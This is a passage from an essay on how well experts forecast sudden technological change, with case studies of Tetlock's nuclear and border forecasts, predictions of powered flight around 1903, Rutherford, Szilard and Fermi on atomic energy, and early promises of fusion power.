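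The difference matters most for catastrophes. In 1997, Tetlock asked 34 people how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average of 5%, and the others 13%. No such attack took place, so the specialists got better scores. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if there had been a nuclear war before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score for their 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. We can't tell from the absence of a war which group was closer to the true risk. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for forecasts of this kind, because it penalises people more heavily for dismissing a disaster that then occurs.

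Alexander made the general point in his essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022). He imagines a security guard in a building that burglars almost never enter. Whenever the guard hears a noise, it turns out to be the wind, and after a while he stops checking. He is nearly always right, but his employer could replace him with a rock that has his opinion written on it. Alexander also describes a futurist who dismisses every announcement of a revolutionary technology and has an excellent record too.

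The guard would say "wind" whether or not there was a burglar, so his opinion is not evidence either way and leaves the odds unchanged. Alexander worries that people will treat it as evidence anyway, and will feel even safer if several experts agree, although they are all following the same rule.

This is a good argument against crediting such experts for their records, but it does not show that a more attentive guard would do better. If burglars sound exactly like the wind, a guard who can only listen can do no better than to assume it is the wind.

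Good calibration does not show that forecasters can tell which changes are more likely to happen. Zucker praises the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi because events they price at 70% happen about 70% of the time. But a forecaster who gives 3% to each of the 100 questions above is also perfectly calibrated, without distinguishing between any of them. The useful test is whether forecasters give higher probabilities to the changes that happen than to those that don't.

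### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock's questions about nuclear weapons and borders allow that test over a longer period. He put the nuclear questions to 13 people in 1988, and both sets to another 34 in 1997. Each person estimated the chance of change within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last of those periods ended in 2022.

Tetlock and colleagues compared these forecasts with two simple rules. One gave every change a probability of zero, so its Brier score equals the share of questions that ended in a change. The other gave every change the rate at which such changes actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance. Lower scores are better:

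| Questions | Share that changed | Always no change | Actual base rate | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

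Assuming no change was as accurate as the specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons over five years, a period when almost nothing happened. People did better in every other comparison in the table because they could see differences between countries, while both rules gave the same forecast for Pakistan and Sweden.

On average, the nuclear specialists gave a probability of 72% to the changes that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. One forecaster said in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006. The researchers chose this example after the outcomes were known, but they judged from the pattern of forecasts that many specialists reasoned similarly. These specialists expected most countries to stay as they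 were, but they named the likely exceptions and gave reasons and sometimes dates.

The specialists did less well on borders. In 1997, they gave an average probability of only 28% to the border changes and secessions that happened within five years, and 37% to those that happened within 25. The second group included a change to the border between Russia and Ukraine. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in February 2022. The averages cover all the changes, so some specialists may have foreseen particular ones. The specialists also saw less risk where borders stayed the same for 25 years, giving those an average 14% chance of changing. But on average they thought the changes that happened were less likely than not, and their expertise gave them no advantage over the other forecasters.

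Many participants also failed to allow for the length of the period. Someone who gives a change a 20% chance over five years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should give it 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their later estimates by less than a constant risk would imply. A low probability that is reasonable for one year can be much too low for 25, even when the forecaster expects the risk to stay constant. Some long-range forecasts were nevertheless too high. Over 25 years, participants overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by about six percentage points on average and underestimated border changes by about three.

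This is thin evidence about forecasts over decades. Only 15 of the participants counted as nuclear specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, with instructions to round very small chances down to zero, and 65% of answers were zero. The questions covered only one period of history, and the researchers chose the subjects because they change slowly. The researchers projected that after a little over 50 years, forecasts about borders would be no better than always answering 50%, but this assumes that accuracy keeps declining in the same way.

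None of the questions was about whether an invention would work. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the specialists did better on nuclear weapons than on borders because the engineering of a bomb is much better understood than the causes of border changes. By 1988, five countries had been openly building nuclear weapons for decades, so the forecasters knew that a bomb was possible and roughly what a government needed to make one. They only had to judge which governments would do it.

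## Powered flight: a breakthrough dismissed weeks before it happened

On 17 December 1903, Orville and Wilbur Wright made four flights in a petrol-engined aeroplane near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, the longest lasting 59 seconds. Ten weeks earlier, a *New York Times* editorial had suggested that a working flying machine might take millions of years. Eight weeks earlier, the astronomer Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known scientists in America, had argued in an essay that the problem might be insoluble. People often cite both forecasts as a warning against expecting things to stay as they are, but the warning is fair only if the evidence available in 1903 supported a more optimistic forecast.

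### What a careful reader could know

Inventors had been failing to fly for centuries, but the recent failures were more informative. In the 1890s the German engineer Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides from hills, steering by shifting his weight. He died in a crash in 1896, and the British glider pilot Percy Pilcher died in another in 1899. The American engineer Octave Chanute surveyed earlier attempts in *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894) and concluded that once engines were light enough, instability would be the main cause of failure. He had tested models carrying bricks, and recalled in *Chanute Experiments* that he found the courage to try full-sized machines only after Lilienthal had shown it could be done.

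Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, concentrated on power. In 1896 his unpiloted steam-driven models, which weighed about 25 pounds, flew more than half a mile. He described them in *McClure's Magazine* the next year. He then built a piloted machine about four times as large in each dimension, with a 52-horsepower petrol engine. It fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903 and failed again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew.

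The Wrights concentrated on control. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from existing data. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, they managed one glide of 389 feet, went home pessimistic and decided to work out lift and drag for themselves. That autumn they tested small model wings in a wind tunnel and used the results to design a better glider. Ptak (2020) describes a 1903 German-language report on that glider's 1902 trials. It had made about 700 flights, the longest covering 189 metres in 26 seconds, and it "promptly obeyed the slightest movement of the rudder". According to the report, the glider now needed an engine to fly several kilometres. The Wrights shared their wind-tunnel figures with Chanute but did not publish the tables, so most outsiders had to judge by the glides.

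### Newcomb's argument

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), Newcomb started from a law of scale. If a builder doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight grows eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing must carry twice the weight. Newcomb saw the same pattern in nature, where most fliers are small insects and the condor struggles to take off after a heavy meal. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and would carry nothing heavier than an insect, although Langley's 25-pound models had flown five years earlier.

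The law is correct for machines of the same shape, but lift also rises with the square of speed, so a machine twice the size can stay up by flying 1.4 times as fast. Its drag, like its weight, grows about eightfold, so it needs about 11 times the power (8 × 1.4) from an engine that weighs eight times as much. Doubling the size therefore requires an engine with 1.4 times as much power for its weight. This was a real obstacle, but engine builders were improving the power-to-weight ratio every year.

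Newcomb also thought that carrying even one person would require a new metal or a new force. The metal would have to be so rigid and light that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size would weigh about 1.1 tonnes, close to his limit, but it would flop. The Wrights got stiffness from structure instead, by setting one cloth-covered wing above another and bracing the two with struts and wires, much as engineers brace a bridge. Chanute had used the same arrangement in a glider in 1896. The Wrights' 1903 aeroplane had about 47 square metres of wing, compared with the 400 in Newcomb's sheet.

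The inventor Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a designer who wants a bigger machine need not keep the same shape. In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), which combines his 1901 and 1903 essays, Newcomb replied that this was "quite true" and that his law covered only machines built on the same model. His argument failed on that premise, because he had shown only that one design could not grow indefinitely, and he needed to show that no design of known materials could carry a person.

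Newcomb's essay of 22 October 1903, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), also argued that because speed alone holds an aeroplane up, a pilot who slows down to land will fall. He imagined speeds of several hundred feet per second, but the Wrights' aeroplane flew at about 45 feet per second through the air, and more slowly over the ground because they took off into the wind. Glider pilots had already landed thousands of times by tilting the wing up near the ground, which kept them flying at lower speeds while the extra drag slowed them. Newcomb also assumed that any engine failure would be fatal, although gliders fly without engines. These were his least excusable mistakes, because anyone who had read about Lilienthal could have corrected them.

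Some of his other premises were sound. A flying machine is useless without a living pilot, whose weight is an extra load that a bird does not carry, and early aeroplanes could not compete with trains on cost.

He also argued from past experience that people had almost never solved a problem on which their predecessors had worked in vain unless they discovered something those predecessors had no conception of. His examples included squaring the circle, but mathematicians had proved that impossible with the permitted tools, and no such proof existed for flight. The record of failure was also a poor guide because, as with the years of AI research discussed earlier, the trials were not alike. An inventor in 1903 had engines and glider results that an inventor in 1803 did not.

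Newcomb's most quoted claim, from the 1906 book, is that the case against "a practicable machine by which men shall fly long distances" is as complete as a demonstration of any physical fact can be. A flight of 59 seconds would not have refuted this, but by October 1905 the Wrights could stay up for half an hour, as American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe Fly* recounts, and few people knew. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* reprinted Newcomb's verdict in 1911, when Harry Atwood flew between the two cities in stages. Newcomb had been more hopeful about undiscovered forces in his 1903 essay, which Todayinsci quotes as saying that the twentieth century would "quite likely" see natural forces that let people fly between continents. In the 1906 version this was only "not impossible".

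### The *New York Times* editorial

*Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* appeared on 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's first failure. The editorial is partly a joke, suggesting that the pilot wore a cork jacket to keep warm in the upper atmosphere. It argues that birds evolved flight over many generations, taking perhaps 1,000 years if they started with rudimentary wings and 10,000 if they started with none. It concludes that mathematicians and mechanics might build a real flying machine in one million to ten million years, if they could also overcome the relation between weight and strength in their materials.

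The editorial doesn't explain why engineers should need a thousand times as long as birds. Engineers ought to be faster, since evolution has no plan and takes at least a generation to try each change, while the Wrights tested many wing shapes in one autumn. The editorial reasonably pointed out that a machine never comes out exactly as its designer calculated, and that a flying machine may tolerate little error. Langley's machine may well have failed for this reason. But the editorial treated its fall as evidence about all flying machines, when it was evidence about only one design and one launching method.

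### Wells and Wilbur Wright

The novelist H. G. Wells did much better in *Anticipations* (1901). He wrote that anyone who knew the work of Langley, Lilienthal, Pilcher, Maxim and Chanute would expect that "very probably before 1950, a successful aeroplane will have soared" and come home safely. (Hiram Maxim had built a huge steam-powered machine that briefly lifted off its rails in 1894.) Wells had no special expertise in flight, but he looked at who was working on the problem and how far they had got, and he set a generous deadline.

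Even so, the Wrights' success would have surprised him. If "very probably" means 90%, and the chance was the same every year, his forecast implied only about a 9% chance of success by the end of 1903. He also doubted that flying would ever seriously change transport, and he could not imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocating its crew and sinking. But his overall record was good. Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, judged about 80% of the predictions in *Anticipations* at least partly right, according to the Wilson Quarterly.

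Generalists could also be wrong about flight. George Sutherland, another writer on the future, published *Twentieth Century Inventions* in the same year. In a passage reproduced in *visions of air-ships hovering over a doomed city* (2011), he called the century's work on aerial and submarine navigation "misdirected ingenuity". Wells had read Sutherland's book and found much of interest in it.

Wilbur Wright's own forecast was worse than Wells's. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* quotes his speech to the Aéro-Club de France on 5 November 1908, in which he confessed to having told Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years" and said he had avoided predictions ever since. Elsewhere, Wilbur remembered saying that people would fly, but not in the brothers' lifetime, while Orville remembered him saying "Not within a thousand years". Wilbur was discouraged when he made the remark, and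 it is not clear which figure, if any, he gave.

Wilbur's lecture to engineers in Chicago in September 1901, the month Newcomb's first essay appeared, is better evidence of what he thought. In a passage quoted in *The Wright Brothers*, he told them that people already knew how to build good enough wings and engines. He said only balance and steering remained, and once somebody had solved them, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". He gave no date, but he named the remaining problem, so his audience knew what to watch for. Newcomb was waiting for a new metal or a new force, and would have seen nothing important in a glider that its pilot could steer.

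### A fair forecast in 1900 and in mid-1903

Laplace's rule gives a rough starting point for a forecast made in 1900. The English engineer George Cayley designed a machine with fixed wings and separate propulsion in 1799, and nobody achieved powered flight in the next 101 years. Counting from 1799, the rule gives about a 1% chance of success in the following year and 9% in the following ten. Counting from Lilienthal's first glides in 1891 would raise the ten-year figure to 50%, and counting from ancient times would lower it to well under 1%. A forecaster could reasonably have given a rough estimate of 10%.

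Wilbur reasoned from a different class of cases, animals that fly. In a legal deposition quoted in Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*, he said that people treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility", but that he and Orville had been impressed by how many very different kinds of animal could fly. That variety was a good reason to think human flight possible, but it did not show when anyone would achieve it.

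By mid-1903 a reader of the aeronautical journals had better evidence. Langley's unpiloted models had shown that an engine could keep a heavier-than-air machine up, and the Wrights had shown with gliders that a pilot could control one. Wilbur had said that control was what was missing. Petrol engines were also getting lighter. In 1901 Alberto Santos-Dumont had used one to drive an airship three and a half miles and back in half an hour, according to a Chanute article excerpted on Todayinsci.

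Counting from Cayley, Laplace's rule gives powered flight a chance of just under 5% of arriving within five years. If this evidence was ten times as likely to appear when flight was less than five years away as when it was further off, it would raise that chance to about a third. If it was 20 times as likely, the chance would be about even. These ratios are guesses, and nothing public pointed to December 1903 in particular. But a forecast in that range would have reflected the long record of failure and still left flight a serious possibility. Langley's crash in October should have lowered the forecast only a little, because his airframe and method of control were different from the Wrights'.

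The Wrights' longest flights grew steadily, from 389 feet in 1901 to about 620 in 1902 and 852 in December 1903. Three figures are not much of a trend, and the last flight had an engine and a strong headwind. But the glides were still improving, and anyone who asked only whether a powered aeroplane had ever carried a person would have missed that progress and seen only failures until the first success. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that airspeed records also rose fairly smoothly after 1903, with no jump of more than ten years' progress until 1956.

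Many people still doubted powered flight after the Wrights had flown. *They Wouldn't Believe* blames this partly on Newcomb, since the public saw no reason to believe two bicycle makers when a famous scientist had explained why flight was impossible. Some caution was justified at first, because early newspaper stories claimed a flight of several kilometres, and Chanute warned a French journal that they were exaggerated. Doubt was much less reasonable after the long flights of 1905, for which the Wrights could name 17 witnesses. Evidence like that can change the mind of a forecaster who gave flight a 5% chance, but someone who thinks flight has been proven impossible will look for a mistake in the reports.

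### "Failure of nerve"

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke used Newcomb as an example of a "failure of nerve", in which someone has all the relevant facts but cannot accept the conclusion they support. Clarke distinguished this from a failure of imagination, in which the vital facts have not yet been discovered and the forecaster does not allow for them.

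The diagnosis fits the evidence Newcomb had, since the glides and Langley's models were public, but it fits his temperament less well. In the same book where he ruled out the aeroplane, he proposed an airship at least 200 feet in diameter and 800 feet long, perhaps made of thin steel, and thought it might travel far faster than an Atlantic liner. He was willing to follow a calculation to a strange conclusion, but he mistakenly applied a calculation about one design to every design.

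Clarke's phrase also doesn't help before the outcome is known, because a sceptic who is right can sound just as stubborn. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* includes the *Times* editorial and Wilbur's fifty-year forecast, but such lists leave out the sceptics who were right. Newcomb was right on other subjects. He mocked a Congress-funded expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off explosives in the sky, and he dismissed a proposed balloon made by pumping the air out of a thin, hollow shell. Few people remember either judgement. The famous mistakes alone therefore cannot show how often sceptics are wrong, since we would also need to count the inventions that never worked.

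Newcomb's argument against the airless balloon was better than his argument against the aeroplane, and a reader could have seen this at the time. No known material could make a simple shell both light enough to float and strong enough to withstand air pressure, and changing the shell's size does not help, because a larger shell needs proportionally thicker walls. For the aeroplane, however, Bell had already identified a design change that avoided the law, and Newcomb had agreed with him.

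## Nuclear energy: a jump that a few people foresaw

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called the hope of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Less than twelve years later, atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Unlike Newcomb, Rutherford knew the subject from his own experiments, and his calculation was correct. Past experience also supported his view, because people had been predicting atomic energy for thirty years and it had not arrived.

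### Energy without a way to release it

After Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, physicists found that uranium and radium give off far more energy per gram than any chemical reaction. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford in Montreal, described the earth as a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator. He turned his 1908 Glasgow lectures on radium into a book, which H. G. Wells drew on for his novel *The World Set Free* (1914). In the novel, scientists produce radioactivity artificially in 1933, and atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war in 1956. Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie did produce artificial radioactivity in early 1934.

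Wells's dates were more accurate than his physics. His bombs work by speeding up radioactive decay and go on exploding for weeks. Rutherford told the US National Academy of Sciences in April 1914 that every attempt to change the rate of decay had failed and that the idea did not look promising, according to Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, a history of reactions to the discovery. He was right, and nobody has ever built a bomb that way. Soddy had himself pointed out that each reaction in a chemical explosive sets off others, but when one radioactive atom breaks up, its neighbours are unaffected.

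Many other forecasts did not come true or had no useful date. An American chemist asked in 1900 whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that atomic energy was inevitable but might take a century, and the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected it to come after travel to the moon. In 1933 a Berlin physicist still hoped to split atoms with lightning, which he and a colleague had tapped on a Swiss mountain. These people had good reason to think the energy existed, but none of them knew how to release it.

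### What Rutherford got right

In 1932, at Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, James Chadwick identified the neutron, a particle with no electric charge, and John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Physicists measure the energy of single particles in electron volts, and each split released about 17 million of them. Newspapers promised an end to manual labour.

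But only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus and split it. Even if each proton carried only 20,000 electron volts, 100 million of them would carry more than 100,000 times the energy that the one success released. Raising the success rate was hard because a nucleus fills a tiny part of its atom and repels protons, and most protons lose their energy to electrons before they reach one. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators at Berkeley, understated the problem when he called it "purely a matter of marksmanship".

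Accounts of Rutherford's speech on 11 September differ on how much he ruled out. In the version Badash and colleagues quote, he correctly dismissed the idea of using atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The report in *The Times*, which Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces, omits this qualification and has him calling it "moonshine" to look for power in the transformation of atoms. His biographer A. S. Eve printed an even stronger statement, in which Rutherford said of controlling atomic energy for commercial use that "we are not likely ever to be able to do so". The calculation about protons could not support that forecast, since it covered only the methods physicists had tried.

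The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford did not mean it as a forecast. According to Backreaction's summary of Jenkin's argument, Rutherford knew that neutrons might release nuclear energy and played down the prospect to delay a terrible weapon. Some evidence supports this. During the First World War, Rutherford said he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy until people could live in peace. Around 1930, he told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. But he was also sceptical in private. He assured an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that if atoms could be made to disintegrate in this way, it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet", and that he slept soundly. He wrote that letter before the neutron was discovered, so it does not refute Jenkin, but it suggests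 that at least some of his doubt was sincere.

### Szilard's missing element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin for London, read about the speech in a newspaper. He recalled in *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968) that he was crossing a street soon afterwards when he saw how to get round Rutherford's problem. If some element absorbed one neutron, split, and emitted two, those two could split two more nuclei, and nobody would have to supply more particles. Neutrons also have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them.

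If every uranium atom that splits causes two more to split, there are 1,024 splits in the tenth step and about a million in the twentieth. A kilogram of uranium contains about 2.5 trillion trillion atoms, so splitting most of them takes about 80 doublings. In a bomb each step lasts roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so the whole process takes less than a millionth of a second. Half of the energy is released in the last step, and ten steps earlier only about a thousandth of it has been released.

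Szilard told the story of the street crossing in 1960, but his patent applications, beginning in March 1934, confirm that he had the idea early. They described a chain reaction and the minimum amount of material it would need. They also listed uranium and thorium among the elements that could release energy by breaking up. He assigned the patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty because that was the only way to keep it secret.

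Szilard didn't know which element would work. He favoured beryllium, partly because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong, and later investigated indium. He wanted to test all 92 elements and thought £2,000 would pay for it, but couldn't raise the money. The historian Weart notes in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought his proposed reactions wouldn't work, and that they were right about the ones he was then considering. On 21 December 1938, after indium had failed too, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

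MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a study of the case, notes that people often cite Szilard for predicting a disruptive technology years ahead. His prediction was conditional. He worked out what property an element would need to sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and what would follow if one had it, but he had no evidence that such an element existed. He stopped looking for one in the same month that two chemists in Berlin found it.

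### Fission and Fermi's 10 per cent

In 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought it was making new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nuclei might be breaking into large pieces, but few physicists took her seriously. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that bombarded uranium contained barium, whose atoms are about half as heavy as uranium's. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch concluded that the nucleus had split in two, a process Frisch named fission. They calculated that each split released about 200 million electron volts. When Frisch explained this to Niels Bohr, Bohr said they had all been fools.

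The next question was whether fission released neutrons. There was good reason to expect that it did. In HackerNoon's example, a nucleus of the common form of uranium has 146 neutrons, while two lighter nuclei it might split into, barium-138 and krypton-86, have only 132 between them. Fermi suggested at once that some of the surplus would escape.

He was less confident that enough would escape. A chain reaction keeps going only if each fission causes, on average, at least one more. At an average of 0.9, a thousand fissions dwindle to about five after 50 steps, while at 1.1 they grow to about 117,000. Each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, so a chain reaction can continue even if 1.5 of them leave through the surface or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split. In January 1939, nobody knew how many neutrons were released or how many would be lost.

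Szilard, by then in New York, asked Fermi through the physicist Isidor Rabi to keep the research secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him why, he said a chain reaction was a remote possibility and put it at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard recalled the exchange two decades later, so the exact figure is uncertain. Writers on AI risk still retell it, for example in "When Leo Szilard Saw the Future," from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

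Rabi's reply was a reason to take precautions, not to raise the estimate. Szilard said that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and preparing for it. Fermi still tested the question immediately, despite the low estimate. By mid-March 1939, he and Szilard, in separate experiments at Columbia University, and Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had all detected neutrons from fission. The Columbia physicists estimated about two per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

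Frisch had a different reason for doubt. When a colleague first suggested a chain reaction to him, he answered that fission must release too few neutrons, because there were still uranium deposits in the ground. This repeated Rutherford's argument about the ancient planet. It shows only that uranium does not explode as it occurs in the ground. It does not rule out a chain reaction in purified uranium placed inside blocks of very pure graphite, an arrangement not found in nature. Frisch also did not know that some natural deposits had sustained chain reactions. French scientists discovered in 1972 that this had happened at Oklo in Gabon about two billion years ago.

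### From a chain reaction to a bomb

Bohr, Fermi and Joliot's team all doubted in 1939 that anyone would soon build an atomic bomb. Weart points out that they were right about the bomb they had in mind, a mass of many tons of natural uranium. Bohr had suggested in February that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. The rest absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Separating uranium-235 from the rest is very difficult because the two are chemically almost identical, and nobody had yet seriously considered doing it on a large scale.

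In the spring of 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, told the British government in a secret memorandum that a bomb would need at least about a pound of pure uranium-235. This estimate was far too low, since a bare sphere needs about 50 kilograms, but even the correct amount was small enough for an aeroplane to carry. American physicists also realised that a reactor could make plutonium, another material for a bomb.

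Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor on 2 December 1942, in Chicago. The United States tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and in August dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

### When confidence stopped being reasonable

Before Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, a forecaster could reasonably give atomic energy a low chance of arriving within 20 years. Every known method used more energy than it released, and nobody had proposed a better one. But a forecast that atomic energy would never arrive was already too strong, because physicists knew that atoms contained the energy.

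Szilard's idea gave forecasters something specific to look for. A low probability was still reasonable, since no one had found a suitable element and his own candidates kept failing. But a physicist could work out what would change that without seeing his secret patent. Asked about nuclear energy in 1934, the Soviet theorist Lev Landau said that charged particles looked hopeless, but that a reaction in which neutrons released more neutrons would solve the problem. In January 1936, Bohr said that practical nuclear energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned. Rutherford was more open in a lecture that month, saying that slow neutrons offered new possibilities if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity using little energy, which a chain reaction would do.

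Confidence in the status quo stopped being reasonable in January 1939. Physicists then knew that neutrons could split uranium, that this released a lot of energy, and that it probably released surplus neutrons too. Fermi's 10% estimate for a chain reaction was defensible for a few weeks, but it should have risen in March, when experiments showed that fission released more than one neutron. A chain reaction required this. If there was perhaps a one in four chance of the same result even if neutron losses made a chain reaction impossible, the experiments raised the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31%. The one in four is a guess, but any plausible value would raise the estimate.

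Some people changed their minds much faster. Robert Oppenheimer, a theorist at Berkeley, "proved" to a colleague that fission was impossible, but he saw the evidence a few hours later and was soon talking about bombs. Outsiders could follow the news too. In an early 1939 editorial quoted by Badash and colleagues, the *New York Times* conceded that Rutherford and other sceptics might have been wrong.

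Doubts about a bomb remained reasonable for about another year, until Frisch and Peierls did their calculation. By then the evidence was being kept secret from most forecasters. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that Western journals had stopped publishing work on fission, and took this as a sign that other countries were building a bomb.

### Seven thousand years of progress

Records of earlier explosives gave no sign that a jump was coming. Katja Grace of AI Impacts calculated in *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (2015) that the energy explosives released per unit weight had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years. The first nuclear weapons added more than eleven doublings. At two doublings per 1,100 years, eleven would have taken about 6,000 years.

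AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the discontinuity at about 7,000 years, one of the largest in the group's survey of technological jumps. The calculation compares the Nagasaki bomb with an exponential trend that starts with gunpowder. A linear trend, or an exponential one without the early gunpowder figures, still gives more than 3,000 years. The number is large partly because earlier progress was slow. At Grace's rate, an explosive only three times as strong as its predecessors would have been a jump of nearly 900 years.

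The first atomic bombs, however, brought no clear improvement in energy per dollar. AI Impacts estimates, in 2014 dollars, that TNT cost about $10,000 per ton in 1920, while each additional early atomic bomb cost about $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent. Spreading the whole cost of the wartime programme over the nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests raises that figure to $111,000. The evidence is weak, and the TNT price excludes the rest of a conventional bomb and the cost of delivering it. One aeroplane could carry an atomic bomb, while delivering the same energy in TNT would have taken thousands of flights.

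Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, finds that the history of nuclear weapons doesn't fit one explanation for why progress in cost might be smooth. According to that explanation, people start a project as soon as it is worth the money, before it can become a great bargain. But nobody had been waiting for atomic bombs to become affordable, because a few years earlier most physicists did not think they were possible.

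### Physics or factories

*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) attributes the size of the jump mainly to physics. By its figures, completely fissioning a kilogram of uranium releases about 17 million times as much energy as exploding a kilogram of TNT. The first bombs lost nearly all of this advantage but were still thousands of times as powerful as TNT for their weight. Inventors often start with a weak version of a new machine and improve it, but a chain reaction needs a critical mass, the minimum amount of material that keeps it going. Grace concludes that the first nuclear bomb was unlikely to be only slightly better than TNT.

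A commenter objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible, citing the American Davy Crockett, which had a yield of about ten tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms, so it was more than 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The weapon also came after years of further development. Building a weaker bomb in 1945 would have saved little, because the scarce ingredient was the uranium or plutonium.

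Wartime spending, rather than physics, explains why the bomb arrived in 1945. About 90% of the programme's cost went on building factories and producing the fissile material. The total, spread over several years, was roughly 1% of one year's American output. Without the war, a government might have spent less and waited longer, but the jump in explosive power would probably have been similar.

The work leading up to the jump was more gradual than the record of explosive power suggests. Fermi's team built dozens of trial assemblies of uranium and graphite to measure how many new neutrons each neutron would produce in a very large version. The figure was about 0.87 in 1941 and passed 1 in the summer of 1942, as the team obtained purer materials and improved the layout. Anyone with access to those measurements could see a chain reaction getting closer while the most powerful explosive was still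 chemical.

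## Fusion power and driverless cars: decades of early forecasts

Physicists went from discovering fission to running a reactor in four years, and many expected fusion power to follow within a generation. Fusion joins light nuclei, whereas fission splits heavy ones. The United States had used fusion in a bomb test in 1952, so it was clear that it released energy. As of late 2026, no power station sells electricity from fusion. Companies that promised driverless cars in the 2010s also missed their dates, but one of them now sells hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week. A forecaster who predicted every January that neither technology would arrive that year would have been right about both for years, and would still be right about fusion.

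### The twenty-year forecast

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference in Geneva by predicting that within two decades someone would find a way to release fusion energy "in a controlled manner". Time magazine took this to mean useful electric power by 1975, and reported that some scientists thought him highly optimistic, while Bhabha considered the forecast conservative. According to Modern Power Systems, when a reporter at the next conference, in 1958, asked how long it would take now, he answered, "Twenty minus two." Bhabha had more or less kept to his date, so his forecast could be checked, unlike the joke that fusion is always twenty years away. By 1975 no experiment had released as much fusion energy as it took to heat the fuel.

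In 1958 Britain briefly seemed to be ahead of schedule in developing fusion power. ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at Harwell, used magnetic fields to squeeze a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have come loose from their nuclei. According to *Sixty years ago* (2018), a history published by the international fusion project ITER, the machine began producing neutrons in August 1957. Fusion of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, releases neutrons, but so do other processes. On 24 January 1958 John Cockcroft, who ran British nuclear research, told 400 reporters that nobody had proved where ZETA's neutrons came from. When they pressed him, he said he was 90% certain that the source was fusion (ITER, 2018). Most newspapers promised electricity from the method in 20 years (Pease, *The story of 'Britain's Sputnik'*, 2008).

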